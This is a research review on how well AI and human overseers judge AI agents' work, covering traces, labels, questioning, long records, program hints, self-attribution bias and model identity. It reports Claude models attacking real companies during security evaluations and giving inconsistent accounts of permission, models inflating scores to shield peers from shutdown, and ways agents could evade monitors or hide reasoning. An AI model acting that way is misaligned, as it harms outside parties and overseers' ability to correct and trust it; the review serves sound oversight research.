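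The researchers varied only the trace. Every overseer judged each recommendation with no trace, with a four-step summary, and with two longer accounts that went through each requirement. The more elaborate account also included a claim that the agent had re-examined the requirement most in doubt, which was false whenever the recommendation was wrong. All the traces came from a template and supported the recommendation whether it was right or wrong. They therefore gave no information about whether a recommendation was correct, and an ideal judge would have ignored them.

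Five AI models made 4,551 usable judgements. They caught 99.3% of the errors without a trace and 100% with the most elaborate one, so a confident trace didn't make them accept more bad recommendations. In 98% of these catches, they named the requirement that the restaurant failed, so they weren't just rejecting everything. The traces did change how the models judged correct recommendations. The pooled figures below are for reviews that didn't say which restaurant they described.

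| Trace | Errors rejected | Correct work rejected | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 39% | 80% | 2.42 | −0.94 |
| Short summary | 99% | 50% | 75% | 2.25 | −1.12 |
| Detailed | 100% | 60% | 70% | 2.66 | −1.59 |
| Detailed, with claimed re-check | 100% | 60% | 70% | 2.68 | −1.58 |

Accuracy fell by ten points, while sensitivity (d′) hardly changed and the criterion (c) became more negative, so the overseers needed less evidence to reject. The problem was their criterion, but someone who looked only at accuracy might have replaced them with more capable models. The d′ figures are rough because the overseers missed so few errors that each miss has a large effect on the estimate.

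**Labels** on the reviews helped a great deal. When Chen and colleagues added the name of the restaurant to each excerpt, false rejections fell in every overseer. The three overseers that were most sensitive to the trace rejected these shares of correct work:

| Overseer | Unlabelled, no trace | Unlabelled, fullest trace | Labelled, no trace | Labelled, fullest trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 58% | 96% | 25% | 65% |
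| MiniMax M2.5 | 53% | 75% | 26% | 54% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37% | 58% | 5% | 30% |

Without labels, the overseers explained about 60% of their false rejections by saying that they couldn't tell which restaurant a review described. With labels, this reason disappeared. Designers can easily create the same problem, for example with a dashboard that collects every complaint about price but drops the product names. Even with labels, though, false rejections rose steeply with the trace. In about half of these cases, the overseers treated a requirement as failed because no review confirmed it. A longer trace contains more claims that such an overseer can find unproven. But length alone doesn't explain the effect, since Qwen rejected slightly more correct work with the detailed trace (98%) than with the longer one that included a claimed re-check (96%).

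The other two overseers, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, were much less sensitive to the trace. Without labels, it raised their false rejections from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37%, respectively, and with labels it had no clear effect. The reason for the difference between overseers is unclear from the study, because the five models differ in size, developer and training. An organisation also can't rely on an overseer's confidence to catch false rejections. Qwen reported an average confidence of 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected correct work and 94.9 when it rightly accepted it. Gemma was less confident when it wrongly rejected correct work, averaging 75.6 compared with 91.3 when it rightly accepted it.

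Chen and colleagues calculate that a detailed trace is worth showing only if a missed error is at least about 15 times as bad as a false alarm. Their calculation assumes that half of the work is wrong. If only 1 item in 100 were wrong, and the hit and false-alarm rates stayed the same, a missed error would have to be roughly 1,500 times as bad.

The high hit rate applies only where the evidence is plainly visible. Every error broke a single, clearly defined requirement, and the review that exposed it was always on the screen. An overseer who sees an $80 bill doesn't need to trust a sentence about low prices. If the agent had concealed the error, the trace might have been the overseer's only evidence, and the false claim of a re-check could have misled them. A participant in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study of web agents was misled in this way, believing a trace that listed an item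 missing from the basket. Chen and colleagues tested neither buried errors nor human overseers, so their result doesn't show that overseers can resist a false account in general.

### Questions and answers

An overseer who doubts an agent's report can question the agent. OpenAI tried this after a model had finished its work, while the model could still see its original reasoning. OpenAI asked the model directly, for example, whether it had used a hint or done "something sketchy". The model reasoned again before it answered, and monitors that read this new reasoning did better than before, especially when the model had originally reasoned very little. Repeating the question helped further. Monitors that saw only the new answer improved less. OpenAI concludes that models are not forthcoming with the user but reveal more in their reasoning, though it calls these results preliminary.

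Shan and colleagues measured separately how much a monitor's question and an agent's answer helped judges. An AI monitor could question the agent during its task. Two judges later scored each run using the record up to just before the monitor's first question, then with the question added, and then with both the question and the agent's answer. The researchers treated each score as the probability that the agent had a secret goal and calculated its log loss, a penalty that grows as a judge becomes more confident in the wrong verdict. On the usual scale, a judge that always gives a probability of 50% has a log loss of 0.69.

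Three monitors and two judges made six pairs. Seeing the question improved log loss by 0.04 to 0.11. The average was 0.07, about the same as raising the probability of the correct verdict from 60% to 65%. In five of the six pairs, the 95% interval excluded zero. The effect of then seeing the answer ranged from 0.05 worse to 0.07 better. It averaged less than 0.01, and every interval included zero.

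The question probably helped by pointing the judge to the suspicious part of the run's record. It contained no new fact about the agent, because the monitor wrote it from that record, and a perfect judge who had read the same record would have learned nothing from it. Directing the judge's attention this way would improve matching without changing predictability. Shan and colleagues note that the question also shows which behaviour another monitor thought worth asking about. If that monitor is wrong, its question could also mislead later judges.

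The agent that answered knew whether it had a secret goal. Under the most intensive questioning, 28% to 31% of first answers disclosed that goal. These disclosures should have helped the judges considerably, so other answers may have falsely reassured them. The intervals are also wide enough to include a modest benefit.

The questions and answers helped most when judges saw actions without reasoning. When Shan and colleagues removed all the questions and answers from the records, average AUROC fell by 0.09 for these judges, but by only about 0.02 for those who could read the reasoning. Changes of about 0.02 also appeared in runs that had no questions to remove. Questioning an agent may therefore partly substitute for reading its reasoning when a developer withholds that reasoning or can't obtain it.

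### What the models knew when they broke in

When Anthropic assessed four break-ins by Claude models in September 2026, it examined the models' reasoning and their answers to questions. In each case, the model had to break into a fictional company's computers and find secret information. Its instructions didn't say which systems were off limits. They said it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected.

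An overseer who saw only the commands would see an AI attacking real organisations, but reading the instructions as well might lead them to see a model doing its assigned exercise in what it had reason to think was a simulation. The models regularly described the internet as simulated in their reasoning, which supported this more charitable view. Anthropic took this view of three of the cases in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026), but in a later assessment it compared the stated reasons with other evidence and reached a different verdict for each model.

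In the case that Anthropic judged most worrying, Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package, which 15 outside systems installed. At one point it wrote that a website "smells like the REAL internet", but in its next step it decided that the site was probably simulated. When Anthropic showed the tool results one at a time to separate copies of the model, the copies judged 79% of them to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised signs of a real system in its reasoning at only 1% of its actions. Its stated belief also seems to have had little influence on what it did. When Anthropic replayed a key decision with stronger evidence that the target was real, the model acknowledged that possibility in about 88% of replays, up from 11%, but still went ahead roughly 45% of the time, about the same rate as before.

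Claude Opus 4.7 wrote plainly that its target was a real company. It assumed the company was part of the exercise because it could reach the company's website and the company's name nearly matched the fictional target's. The replays supported this explanation. Adding a record showing that the business was long established made no difference, but a notice forbidding access cut the share of replays in which the model acted against the company from 69% to 23%. An explicit prohibition from the operator cut it to zero. Anthropic still judged the model reckless because it had barely considered whether it had permission.

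An internal research model tested at length whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a replica. It later recognised the name of a real company and stopped its attack. When Anthropic replayed the run from the moment of recognition, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of attempts, so an overseer who read only the original record might give the model too much credit for its caution.

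An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried to quit the exercise, but the command to quit didn't work, and it tried seven more times before the run ended. Anthropic is less concerned about this case, largely because of these attempts, though it has also studied the case less closely. To an overseer who didn't know about the attempts to quit, the model would simply appear to have kept attacking.

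The models' answers to direct questions varied with how they were questioned, so an overseer who asked only one question could have gotten a different account than another question would have produced. When asked whether it had permission, Opus 4.7 said yes 75% of the time. When Anthropic then asked who had granted the permission and whether it covered a real company's systems, the model admitted every time that it had no such permission. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers to an ordinary question, and in 27% when the question was described as a private note that the operators would not read.

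Anthropic also tested several of its monitors on three of the incidents. The table compares an offline monitor, which reviews records afterward and normally reads the agent's reasoning, with the Claude Code monitor, which works without that reasoning.

| Model | Offline monitor, with reasoning | Offline monitor, without reasoning | Claude Code's monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Flagged about 1% of actions | Flagged about 50% | Would block 66% |
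| Opus 4.7 | Flagged about 50% during the attack | Not reported | Would block 55% |
| Internal research model | Caught the incident | Flagged nothing | Would block 7% |

The agent's reasoning had opposite effects on the offline monitor in two of these cases. Mythos 5 repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation, which convinced the monitor that the model's actions were allowed. The internal research model's actions didn't look harmful to the monitor, and it caught the incident only because the model had noticed the harm and written about it. With the offline monitor alone, neither always withholding the reasoning nor always relying on it would have caught both incidents.

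The jump from 1% to 50% for Mythos 5 doesn't show that the offline monitor judges better without the agent's reasoning. Without that reasoning, the monitor might also flag ordinary security exercises, in which the same commands would be legitimate because the targets really are simulated. Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for those exercises.

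## When does a longer record make judgement worse?

False statements in Mythos 5's reasoning misled Anthropic's offline monitor. An overseer can also judge less accurately when everything added to the record is true, although an ideal judge could not. A real overseer may miss the one line that matters among thousands, or fail to connect two relevant lines that are far apart. Harmless material may also make it suspicious.

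Harmless steps can make an overseer's judgement worse. Suppose, as an invented example, that an overseer adds up a little suspicion from every step. Each harmless step adds 0.1 points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.3, and a violation adds 3 points. Good runs of 25 steps average 2.5 points and bad ones 5.5, with a standard deviation of 1.5, so d′ is 2. In runs of 400 steps, the averages are 40 and 43 and the standard deviation is 6, so d′ is only 0.5. A cut-off of 4 points, which suits the short runs, would also flag every long one. The violation adds the same 3 points in a long run, but the overseer also gives weight to many more steps that deserve none. In the lens model, this would appear as a fall in matching, which can cancel a rise in predictability.

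An overseer can be right by accident. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) tested a filter of 847 text patterns that flagged 86% of the runs in which a coding agent broke its rules. More than three quarters of its alerts came on harmless steps before the violation, so a hit rate based only on whether a run was flagged would count those false alarms as successes.

### Good and bad versions of the same run

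*Paranoid Monitors* (Yang, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) tested seven Claude models as monitors on a task much like the repayments to Ben. An agent had to read a user's emails, work out what she owed her friends, and pay them. The monitor saw the agent's actions and their results, but not its private reasoning, and gave each run a suspicion score from 1 to 5.

The original runs were typically 20,000 to 30,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). The researchers inserted extra email and file searches to produce runs in six length bands, from under 10,000 tokens to over 50,000. They placed a violation at the beginning, middle or end, with 20 runs for each combination of length and position. Every bad run had a matching good version without the violation. There were four kinds of violation, each of which required the monitor to find or track a different kind of fact:

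| What the monitor had to do | Violation |
|---|---|
| Retrieve a detail | The agent pays an address slightly different from the one the user gave |
| Track who is who | The user names a role, a file says who holds it, and the agent pays someone else |
| Add up scattered actions | The agent splits a large forbidden transfer into smaller ones |
| Apply a restriction | The user allows spending for one purpose, and the agent uses money set aside for another |

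Yang and colleagues measured performance with the **suspicion gap**:

suspicion gap = mean score of bad runs − mean score of good runs

The gap is the average score for bad runs minus the average for good ones, so averages of 4.2 and 1.7 give a gap of 2.5. The largest possible gap is 4. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest Sonnet model tested, the gap shrank as runs grew longer and was close to zero in runs above 50,000 tokens. The decline was steepest for altered addresses and split payments. For the other two kinds of violation, the gap was small at every length, so length can't be the main reason the monitor missed them.

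Yang and colleagues also report "paranoia", where monitors gave good runs higher scores than bad ones, in some records of more than 30,000 tokens. With so few runs in each group, the measured gap would sometimes be negative by chance even if the true gap were zero. The gap alone can't reveal paranoia either, because it is zero both when a monitor scores every run 4 and when it scores every run 1. It also ignores the spread of scores, so a monitor that always gave bad runs 1.2 and good runs 1.0 would have a tiny gap despite a perfect AUROC.

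### Extracting the facts first

The remedy that Yang and colleagues propose divides the work between two models. In the case of the role, it works as follows:

1. The first model reads the whole record. Its instructions describe it as a data validator and don't ask how suspicious the agent looks.
2. It fills in a short form, which the researchers call a ledger, with the role the user named, the person the file gives for that role, and the person the agent paid.
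3. It writes PASS if the two people match and FAIL if they don't.
4. The second model sees only the ledger and gives a suspicion score from 1 to 5.

With this method, Sonnet 4.5's gap stayed above 1.5 for most kinds of violation, even in the longest runs. All seven models got better at spotting broken restrictions. The weakest, Claude Haiku 3.5, improved little on the more complex kinds of violation, so a model needs some minimum ability to fill in the ledger correctly.

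The method had a weakness with split payments. The first model listed and counted the payments but gave no verdict, and the second model sometimes flagged nothing in the list. It hadn't been given the user's request or the forbidden total, and three modest payments look ordinary without those facts. The extraction had removed information the second model needed, which lowers predictability. *ScopeJudge* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that monitors of security-testing agents caught almost no out-of-scope actions when they saw a general policy but not the user's request.

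The ledger did stop some monitors from refusing to assess runs with split payments. Claude Haiku 4.5, working alone, refused every one of these runs up to 40,000 tokens and 80% to 87% of the longer ones. Yang and colleagues think it mistook the job for a request to help with money laundering. Length didn't cause the refusals, since they were most common on the shorter runs.

### The padding and the prompts

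The inserted searches make it hard to tell whether length itself made the monitors' judgement worse. For altered addresses, inserted material made up about 10% of runs of 20,000 to 30,000 tokens and 47% of runs in the next length band. For roles, the share rose from 2% to 47%. Paranoia therefore appeared at the same length as heavy padding. Also, although the single monitor's instructions said that reading available information was never suspicious, its scoring guide listed gathering information for no apparent purpose as grounds for high suspicion. A good run full of pointless searches fits that description, so the monitor may have been following its guide when it suspected one.

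Split payments don't fit the explanation that padding caused the decline. The inserted share stayed between 6% and 10% in every band, so these runs must have grown longer in some other way.

The comparison between the two methods is also uneven. The researchers wrote a separate extraction prompt for each kind of violation, while the single monitor had to look for anything concerning. For three of the four kinds, the first model, which was meant to be neutral, had already decided whether the agent broke the rule, and the second model's scoring guide assigned the lowest score to a PASS and a high score to a FAIL. Much of the improvement may have come from telling the monitor what to check. Giving a single monitor the same question would have tested this.

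Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, ran a similar test on short exchanges. The monitor had to block replies that revealed one customer's details to another. Xu controlled how much a reply could reveal about whether it was a leak, using the total-variation distance (TV), which is 0 when leaks and proper replies look exactly alike and 1 when they never overlap. If balanced accuracy is the average of the hit rate and the share of good cases passed,

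best possible balanced accuracy = ½ + ½ × TV

In the easiest condition, where TV was 1, an assistant might answer a question about a delivery address with a blood type. A 20-line program got every case right, but nine language models averaged only 60.9%. Xu then added an instruction to check whether the answer was the right kind of thing for the question. In the seven models tested both ways, the average rose from 58.9% to 83.8%. The instruction made no useful difference when TV was 0, as the formula implies, because no instruction can supply missing evidence. These monitors read short texts and still overlooked an obvious mismatch until they were told to check for it, so a monitor's failure on a long record isn't necessarily due to length.

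### Longer records in other experiments

Yang and colleagues' models are now old, and agents' records are often much longer than 50,000 tokens. Later studies of newer models and different kinds of record have had mixed results.

In *TRAJDEBUG*, Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026) gave models failed runs without padding and asked them to find the earliest mistake that caused the failure. They tested seven models directly, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, along with three existing diagnostic systems. Accuracy fell from 35–50% on short runs to below 15% on long ones. Long runs have more steps to choose from and contain more mistakes. In a sample of 50 failed runs, Qi and colleagues counted 381 mistakes, only 50 of which were decisive, and the agents later repaired most of the others. The seven models tested directly received shortened records when runs were too long, so they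 may have failed on some long runs because they had too little context.

Qi and colleagues' system, TRAJDEBUG, keeps the task and the current step in full, summarises the two previous steps, and reduces everything earlier to brief notes. When it reports a mistake, it must quote both the mistaken text and the text that contradicts it. It then checks whether the agent later repaired the mistake. On coding runs averaging 120 steps, TRAJDEBUG raised the underlying model's accuracy from 17% to 24%. Accuracy fell to 15% when the researchers replaced the notes with simple truncation. Summaries can therefore help an overseer, but these runs involved honest errors, and an agent that wanted to hide something might hide it in a detail that brief notes would omit.

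*AgentProcessBench* (2026) also found a decline. On the longest quarter of its records, models were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate at locating the first error. Their accuracy in judging individual steps fell less, by 4 to 13 points. A version of Gemini that reasoned before answering stayed fairly stable, while the version that didn't reason got much worse.

*TraceSafe* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, found that 20 monitoring models still performed well on longer records of tool calls, and that detection improved in later stages. The paper suggests that more steps let a model judge what an agent does instead of relying on descriptions of its tools. The extra steps added relevant evidence, whereas the extra searches in Yang and colleagues' study mostly did not.

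Averages can hide differences between monitors. In another experiment, Xu gave seven models two runs to compare and a rule for comparing them, then lengthened the records from 2 to 64 turns. Two models lost up to 39 percentage points, while the other five stayed level or improved by up to 9. Average performance declined smoothly, although no individual model's did. Performance on short records didn't predict which models would fail.

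A longer record can also make a monitor too trusting. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) found that AI judges took long, complex sequences of actions as evidence that an agent had finished its task, even when none of the actions had changed anything. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5's AUROC was 0.37 when it didn't see the task and 0.29 when it did, both worse than guessing. The extra context made the judge rely more confidently on the wrong cue, or at least didn't correct it.

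### Short hints from program analysis

A designer can also keep the whole record and mark the parts worth checking. *Back to Basics* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) did this for six inexpensive monitors. The agent in the bad runs was Claude Opus 4.6, a stronger model than the monitors, and the attacks had been refined to look harmless. The monitors couldn't see the agent's reasoning.

Each monitor already worked in two stages. An extractor read the whole run and selected the most important steps, and an evaluator scored only those. The researchers added three kinds of hint:

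- **Links between steps** connect actions that involve the same file or program, for example when an agent creates a file and runs it much later.
- **Security flags** come from ordinary scanning software, which looks for sensitive material and changes such as an altered firewall.
- **Permission checks** compare each action's effects with a list of what the user's request allows. A separate model writes the list from the request alone.

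On 1,037 bad runs and 620 good ones, hints raised every monitor's AUROC, by as much as 0.21 for the weakest and up to 0.07 for the more capable ones. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, five of the six monitors caught more bad runs with hints, but the best, Qwen3.6-Flash, still caught only 51.8% of them. The hints made the text the monitors read only 16% to 19% longer.

Like the questions in Shan and colleagues' experiment, the hints add no new evidence but help a monitor use the evidence it already has. To find out how they help, Ben-Levi and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 classify 200 misses that each monitor made without hints, then checked how many the monitor corrected when given hints.

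| What the monitor did without hints | Misses | Corrected with hints |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed nothing harmful | 621 | 24% |
| Noticed only part of the attack | 34 | 21% |
| Noticed the attack but accepted an innocent explanation | 273 | 23% |
| Noticed the attack but scored it too low | 272 | 32% |

About half of the misses came from overlooking the attack, and very few from noticing only part of it. In 45% of misses, the monitor saw the harmful act but didn't flag the run, which a better search couldn't fix. With hints, monitors seldom overlooked attacks, and most of the remaining misses came from accepting excuses or giving low scores.

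Some of the corrections may be luck. The evaluator can give different scores to the same evidence, so a second attempt without hints would also have caught some of the missed attacks. This inconsistency also makes it less accurate. In a smaller test with hints, averaging five scores instead of using one raised Qwen3.6-Flash's AUROC from 0.81 to 0.86. The evaluator's ability mattered too. With GPT-4.1-mini as both extractor and evaluator, AUROC was 0.68. Using Qwen as the extractor raised it to 0.71, while using Qwen as the evaluator raised it to 0.79.

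The hints were also well matched to the attacks in the test. The scanning rules covered changes to firewalls and user privileges, and two of the four hidden tasks in the bad runs involved such changes. Nearly 90% of the attacks with a known location received a hint that identified them. An agent that knew the rules could try to avoid triggering them, or trigger them so often that the hints became useless. Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest also running a monitor without hints, so that an attack no hint had marked would still face ordinary monitoring.

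## Does it help to know which model acted?

Naming the model that acted adds at most a line to the overseer's context. The name contains no information about the run itself, but if someone has measured the share of that model's runs that are bad, the overseer can use that share as a prior rate before looking at this run.

### What a rate of misbehaviour adds

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much the rate matters. If p is the share of runs that are bad, H the monitor's hit rate and F its false-alarm rate, then

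probability that a flagged run is bad = H·p / (H·p + F·(1 − p))

Suppose a monitor catches 90% of bad runs and wrongly flags 1% of good ones. The table covers 100,000 runs by each of two invented models.

| | Safer model (1 bad run in 1,000) | Riskier model (1 in 50) |
|---|---|---|
| Bad runs | 100 | 2,000 |
| Bad runs flagged | 90 | 1,800 |
| Good runs flagged | 999 | 980 |
| Share of flags that are right | 8% | 65% |
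| Bad runs among those passed | 1 in 9,900 | 1 in 490 |

The monitor has the same sensitivity and criterion in both columns, but a reviewer of its flags would see 11 false alarms for every real case from the safer model, and about one false alarm for every two real cases from the riskier model. The rate of bad runs matters for unflagged runs too. A run by the riskier model that the monitor didn't flag is still about twice as likely to be bad as an unchecked run by the safer model.

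A flag multiplies the odds of misbehaviour by H/F, here 90, whichever model acted. Before the flag, the odds are 1 to 999 for the safer model and 1 to 49 for the riskier one, so evidence about 20 times weaker justifies the same concern about the riskier model.

Whether it is acceptable for 8% of flags to be right depends on what happens after a run is flagged. Ben-Levi and colleagues assume that a person with limited time reviews each flagged run, so they choose a cut-off that keeps false alarms on good runs at a fixed low rate. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) points out that a monitor with many false alarms can still be useful if responding to a flag takes little effort, such as having the agent generate another action.

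A model's name can help an overseer compare runs by different models, but not runs by the same model. If half of all runs come from each of the two invented models, an overseer who read only the names and always rated the riskier model as more suspicious would have an AUROC of 0.73, but couldn't tell either model's bad runs from its good ones. In the lens model, the name raises predictability in a mixed set of runs and adds nothing when one model produced them all. A monitor can therefore score well on a mixed test set by recognising the agent instead of the misbehaviour, a possibility that *ReplayRCA* had to rule out.

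### When the rate is unknown or wrong

The calculation works only if someone knows the rate for this model, version and kind of task. Versions can differ greatly, as Claude Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 did in Anthropic's replication of a security incident. Rates from such a test don't apply to ordinary work, because the researchers had recreated a situation in which harm was likely. If a company took a rate of 1 in 50 from such a test when the true rate in its own work was 1 in 1,000, its overseers would expect 65% of flags to be right when only 8% would be.

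Low rates of misbehaviour are also hard to measure. If a model behaves well in n independent runs, the upper end of the 95% interval for its misbehaviour rate is about 3/n. It takes around 3,000 runs without misbehaviour to show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. Someone has to check those runs correctly, and the count starts again with each new version of the model.

The monitor's hit rate can also vary between models. If the riskier model hid its misbehaviour well enough to halve the hit rate to 45%, the share of flags that are correct would fall from 65% to 48%, and the monitor would miss 1,100 bad runs instead of 200.

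A name can also help an overseer interpret a cue. For example, a session without temporary files is unusual for Claude Code but normal for the other agent program King and colleagues tested.

### A monitor judging its own action

Very few published experiments seem to have told an overseer which model acted and then scored its verdicts against what the model did. Some designers withhold the model's name without measuring the effect. One monitor in *ORBIT* (2026), a framework for testing groups of agents, receives a single message or tool call at a time, without the history or the identity of the agent that produced it. The closest evidence comes from monitors that judge their own actions and from experiments that labeled pieces of writing.

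A monitor often judges its own actions, for example when a programmer asks a coding agent whether the change it has just written is safe to merge. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested 10 models as monitors of code changes and of actions such as opening links and forwarding emails. Each model rated the same action in different arrangements. In the baseline, the monitor saw the action in a new conversation, as part of the user's message. In the others, the action appeared in the monitor's own earlier turn, or the monitor produced and rated it in a single reply.

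Telling the monitor who had written the code made little difference. When the code was in the user's message, a monitor's average ratings were usually within half a point of each other on a ten-point scale, whether the prompt named the monitor, another model or no one as the author. Putting the action in the monitor's own turn had a much larger effect. In one setting, monitors became five times as likely to approve code that followed an attacker's planted instructions. In a simulated email task, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation, and 0 when the leak was its own earlier action. Large shifts in the other direction were five to ten times rarer. Giving the monitor more room to reason didn't consistently help.

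In the code-review test, GPT-5 wrote fixes for real software problems, and the projects' own tests determined which fixes worked. When GPT-5 rated its fixes in a new conversation, its AUROC was 0.99. This fell to 0.92 when the fix was in its own earlier turn, and to 0.89 when it wrote and rated the fix in one reply. Ratings rose more for faulty fixes than for working ones, so GPT-5 became both more lenient and worse at telling them apart. The code contained the same evidence in every arrangement, so the loss came from how GPT-5 used that evidence.

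The drop in AUROC matters a great deal to anyone who needs few false alarms, even though it looks small. If scores follow the bell curves that d′ assumes, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.99 catches about 83% of bad cases at a false-alarm rate of 1%. At the same false-alarm rate, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.92 catches about 37%, and one with 0.89 catches about 28%.

Developers could easily miss this problem because they usually test monitors on fixed examples written by people or other models. When Khullar and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 rate GPT-5's fixes as if Claude had written them, its AUROC was 0.99 in both arrangements. Across the pairs of models they tested, ratings rose mainly when the same model had written and rated the code. A monitor could therefore pass a test on fixed examples but do worse on its own work, where its cut-off would no longer give the expected hit and false-alarm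 rates. To find the effect, a developer has to test the monitor on actions it produced itself. However, ratings also shifted in a set of computer-use scenarios with fixed actions.

These tests used simple tasks, so they don't show how large the bias would be in a long job, or how often it would hide serious misbehaviour that arose naturally. A simple remedy is for the developer to copy the record into a new conversation before asking for a verdict. Developers may be tempted to ask in the same conversation instead, because that takes less computation when the model can reuse what it has already done.

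### Labels that carry no information

*The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) tested whether labelling a text's source changes how AI models judge it. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the better text in each of 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories. Each text had an invented source label, and the models judged each pair again with the labels swapped. When the first answer was attributed to an expert and the second to an unknown source, GPT-4o chose the first in 62% of pairs. With the labels swapped, it chose the first in 44%, a shift of 18 percentage points. Other pairs of labels produced shifts of 3 to 22 points. The models preferred texts labelled as human to those labelled as AI, and texts labelled as AI to those from an unknown source.

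*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) extended the experiment to six models. Swapping the human and AI labels shifted the models' choices by 7 to 45 points on stories. On factual answers, four of the six models shifted by only 6 or 7 points. Labels giving the author's gender had no consistent effect but still shifted choices by up to 6 points, so the smallest shifts from the human and AI labels may be chance.

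Both papers define their measure as the share of verdicts that changed, but they report the net change in how often a judge chose the first text. Verdicts that changed in opposite directions therefore cancel out. If 20 of 100 verdicts moved towards the expert and 2 moved away, the reported figure would be 18, although 22 had changed. The true shares are at least as large as the published ones.

When the judges explained their choices, they wrote about qualities such as clarity and completeness and almost never mentioned the source. They never mentioned it in the 2025 experiment, and no model in the 2026 experiment mentioned it more than 2% of the time. Someone who checked a monitor by reading its explanations would find almost no sign that the label had affected its judgments.

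Labels affect people too. *The human-authorship halo* (Haverals and Martin, 2025) compared the judgments of 556 people and 13 AI models. The study used 30 passages in which the French writer Raymond Queneau retold one small incident in different styles, along with GPT-4's own version of each. Judges chose the version that better matched the intended style.

| Labels | People choosing GPT-4's version | AI models choosing GPT-4's version |
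|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| True | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Reversed | 61.5% | 64.1% |

The difference between true and reversed labels was 13.7 points for people and 34.3 points for AI models. The true label named GPT-4, but the effects in the AI models were similar in size when the labels were only "AI-authored" and "Human-authored". The models were therefore reacting mainly to whether a text was labelled as AI or human, not to GPT-4's reputation.

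Matters of style have no right answer, so these shifts don't show how much a label reduces accuracy. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) used a task with right answers, asking 505 people to rate the logic of online comments, half of which contained a fallacy. People told that a human wrote the comments, with or without AI help, gave the flawed ones about 3.4 out of 5. People told that an AI wrote them gave 2.5, and people told nothing about the source gave 2.4. Ratings of sound comments were similar in every group, so the human label made people worse at telling sound arguments from flawed ones. The AI label did little harm compared with no label, which is reassuring for oversight, where people usually know that an AI acted.

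GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same comments similar ratings under every label. But *Label Effects* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that eight models all trusted health advice more when it was labelled as human-written. Forty people also trusted it more, but only slightly (3.80 against 3.67 out of 5). Eye-tracking showed that the people looked more at the advice itself when it was labelled as AI-written, so a label may also change how carefully an overseer reads.

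*Structured but Fragile* (2026) found that labels also strongly affected AI judges on a task with a best answer, where there is less room for opinion than there often is about an agent's intent. Four AI models scored strategies for defending computer networks. When the researchers relabelled a poor defender as "optimal", it often scored as high as the truly optimal one, or higher.

### Naming the model

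In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni et al., 2025), ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude each wrote blog posts on ten subjects, and then all three judged the posts with no model names, true names or false names. The name "Claude" generally helped a post and "Gemini" hurt it, whichever model had written it. Gemini chose its own posts as the best 45% of the time without names, but only 11% of the time with true names. False names shifted votes for the best post by up to 50 points, but shifted ratings of particular qualities, such as coherence, by no more than 12. An overseer who answers specific questions about a run may therefore be less open to such bias than one who gives an overall impression, although ten subjects are too few to be sure.

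A model's reputation for good writing is not evidence of whether it conceals its errors. If seeing the model's name leads an overseer to rely on that reputation, the overseer will adjust its verdicts by an amount unrelated to how often the model misbehaves. Bayes' rule would then not help, because the overseer would be applying the wrong prior.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed reputation from the comparison. Ten models each picked sets of 20 story elements from a list of 200 and then rated the sets. The researchers labelled each set either "your own selection" or "another language model", sometimes truthfully and sometimes not. The "own" label raised scores by 0.43 points on a seven-point scale, whoever had made the selection. This effect is similar in size to the small one Khullar and colleagues found when they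 stated the author. A shift of 0.43 is about 7% of the scale's range, and half a point on their ten-point scale is about 5%.

When the selections weren't labeled with the model that made them, seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores than other models' selections. This preference disappeared once Chae and colleagues adjusted for the quality of the selections and the severity of each judge, and excluded two judges that barely distinguished between selections. A model can therefore prefer its own work because the work is good. Even without labels, a simple classifier identified which of the ten models had made a selection 51% of the time, compared with 10% by chance, although the selections contained no text by the models. An agent's trajectory probably reveals more about which model produced it.

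An AI overseer that knows which agent it is judging might also try to protect it. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, every model tested, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, sometimes acted to protect another model without being asked. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports that this included inflating the scores of models that would otherwise have been shut down. A replication, *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, confirmed that models were more protective of a peer that had collaborated well. It found no significant difference between protecting an AI from shutdown and protecting a human employee from dismissal. In these staged situations, the judge knew about the relationship or the consequences. A designer can withhold both from a monitor, along with the agent's name.

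### Can a copy of the agent judge it best?

The strongest reason to use the agent's identity is to choose its monitor. In theory, a copy of the agent has no information gap. Anwar and colleagues use this to explain other researchers' finding that a model trained to hide its reasoning in innocent-looking text was its own best monitor. A copy could therefore have a large advantage over other monitors when the agent reasons in hidden or private ways. But a copy isn't inherently less prone to elicitation error, which is probably the larger problem for current models, and bias towards its own actions would add to that error.

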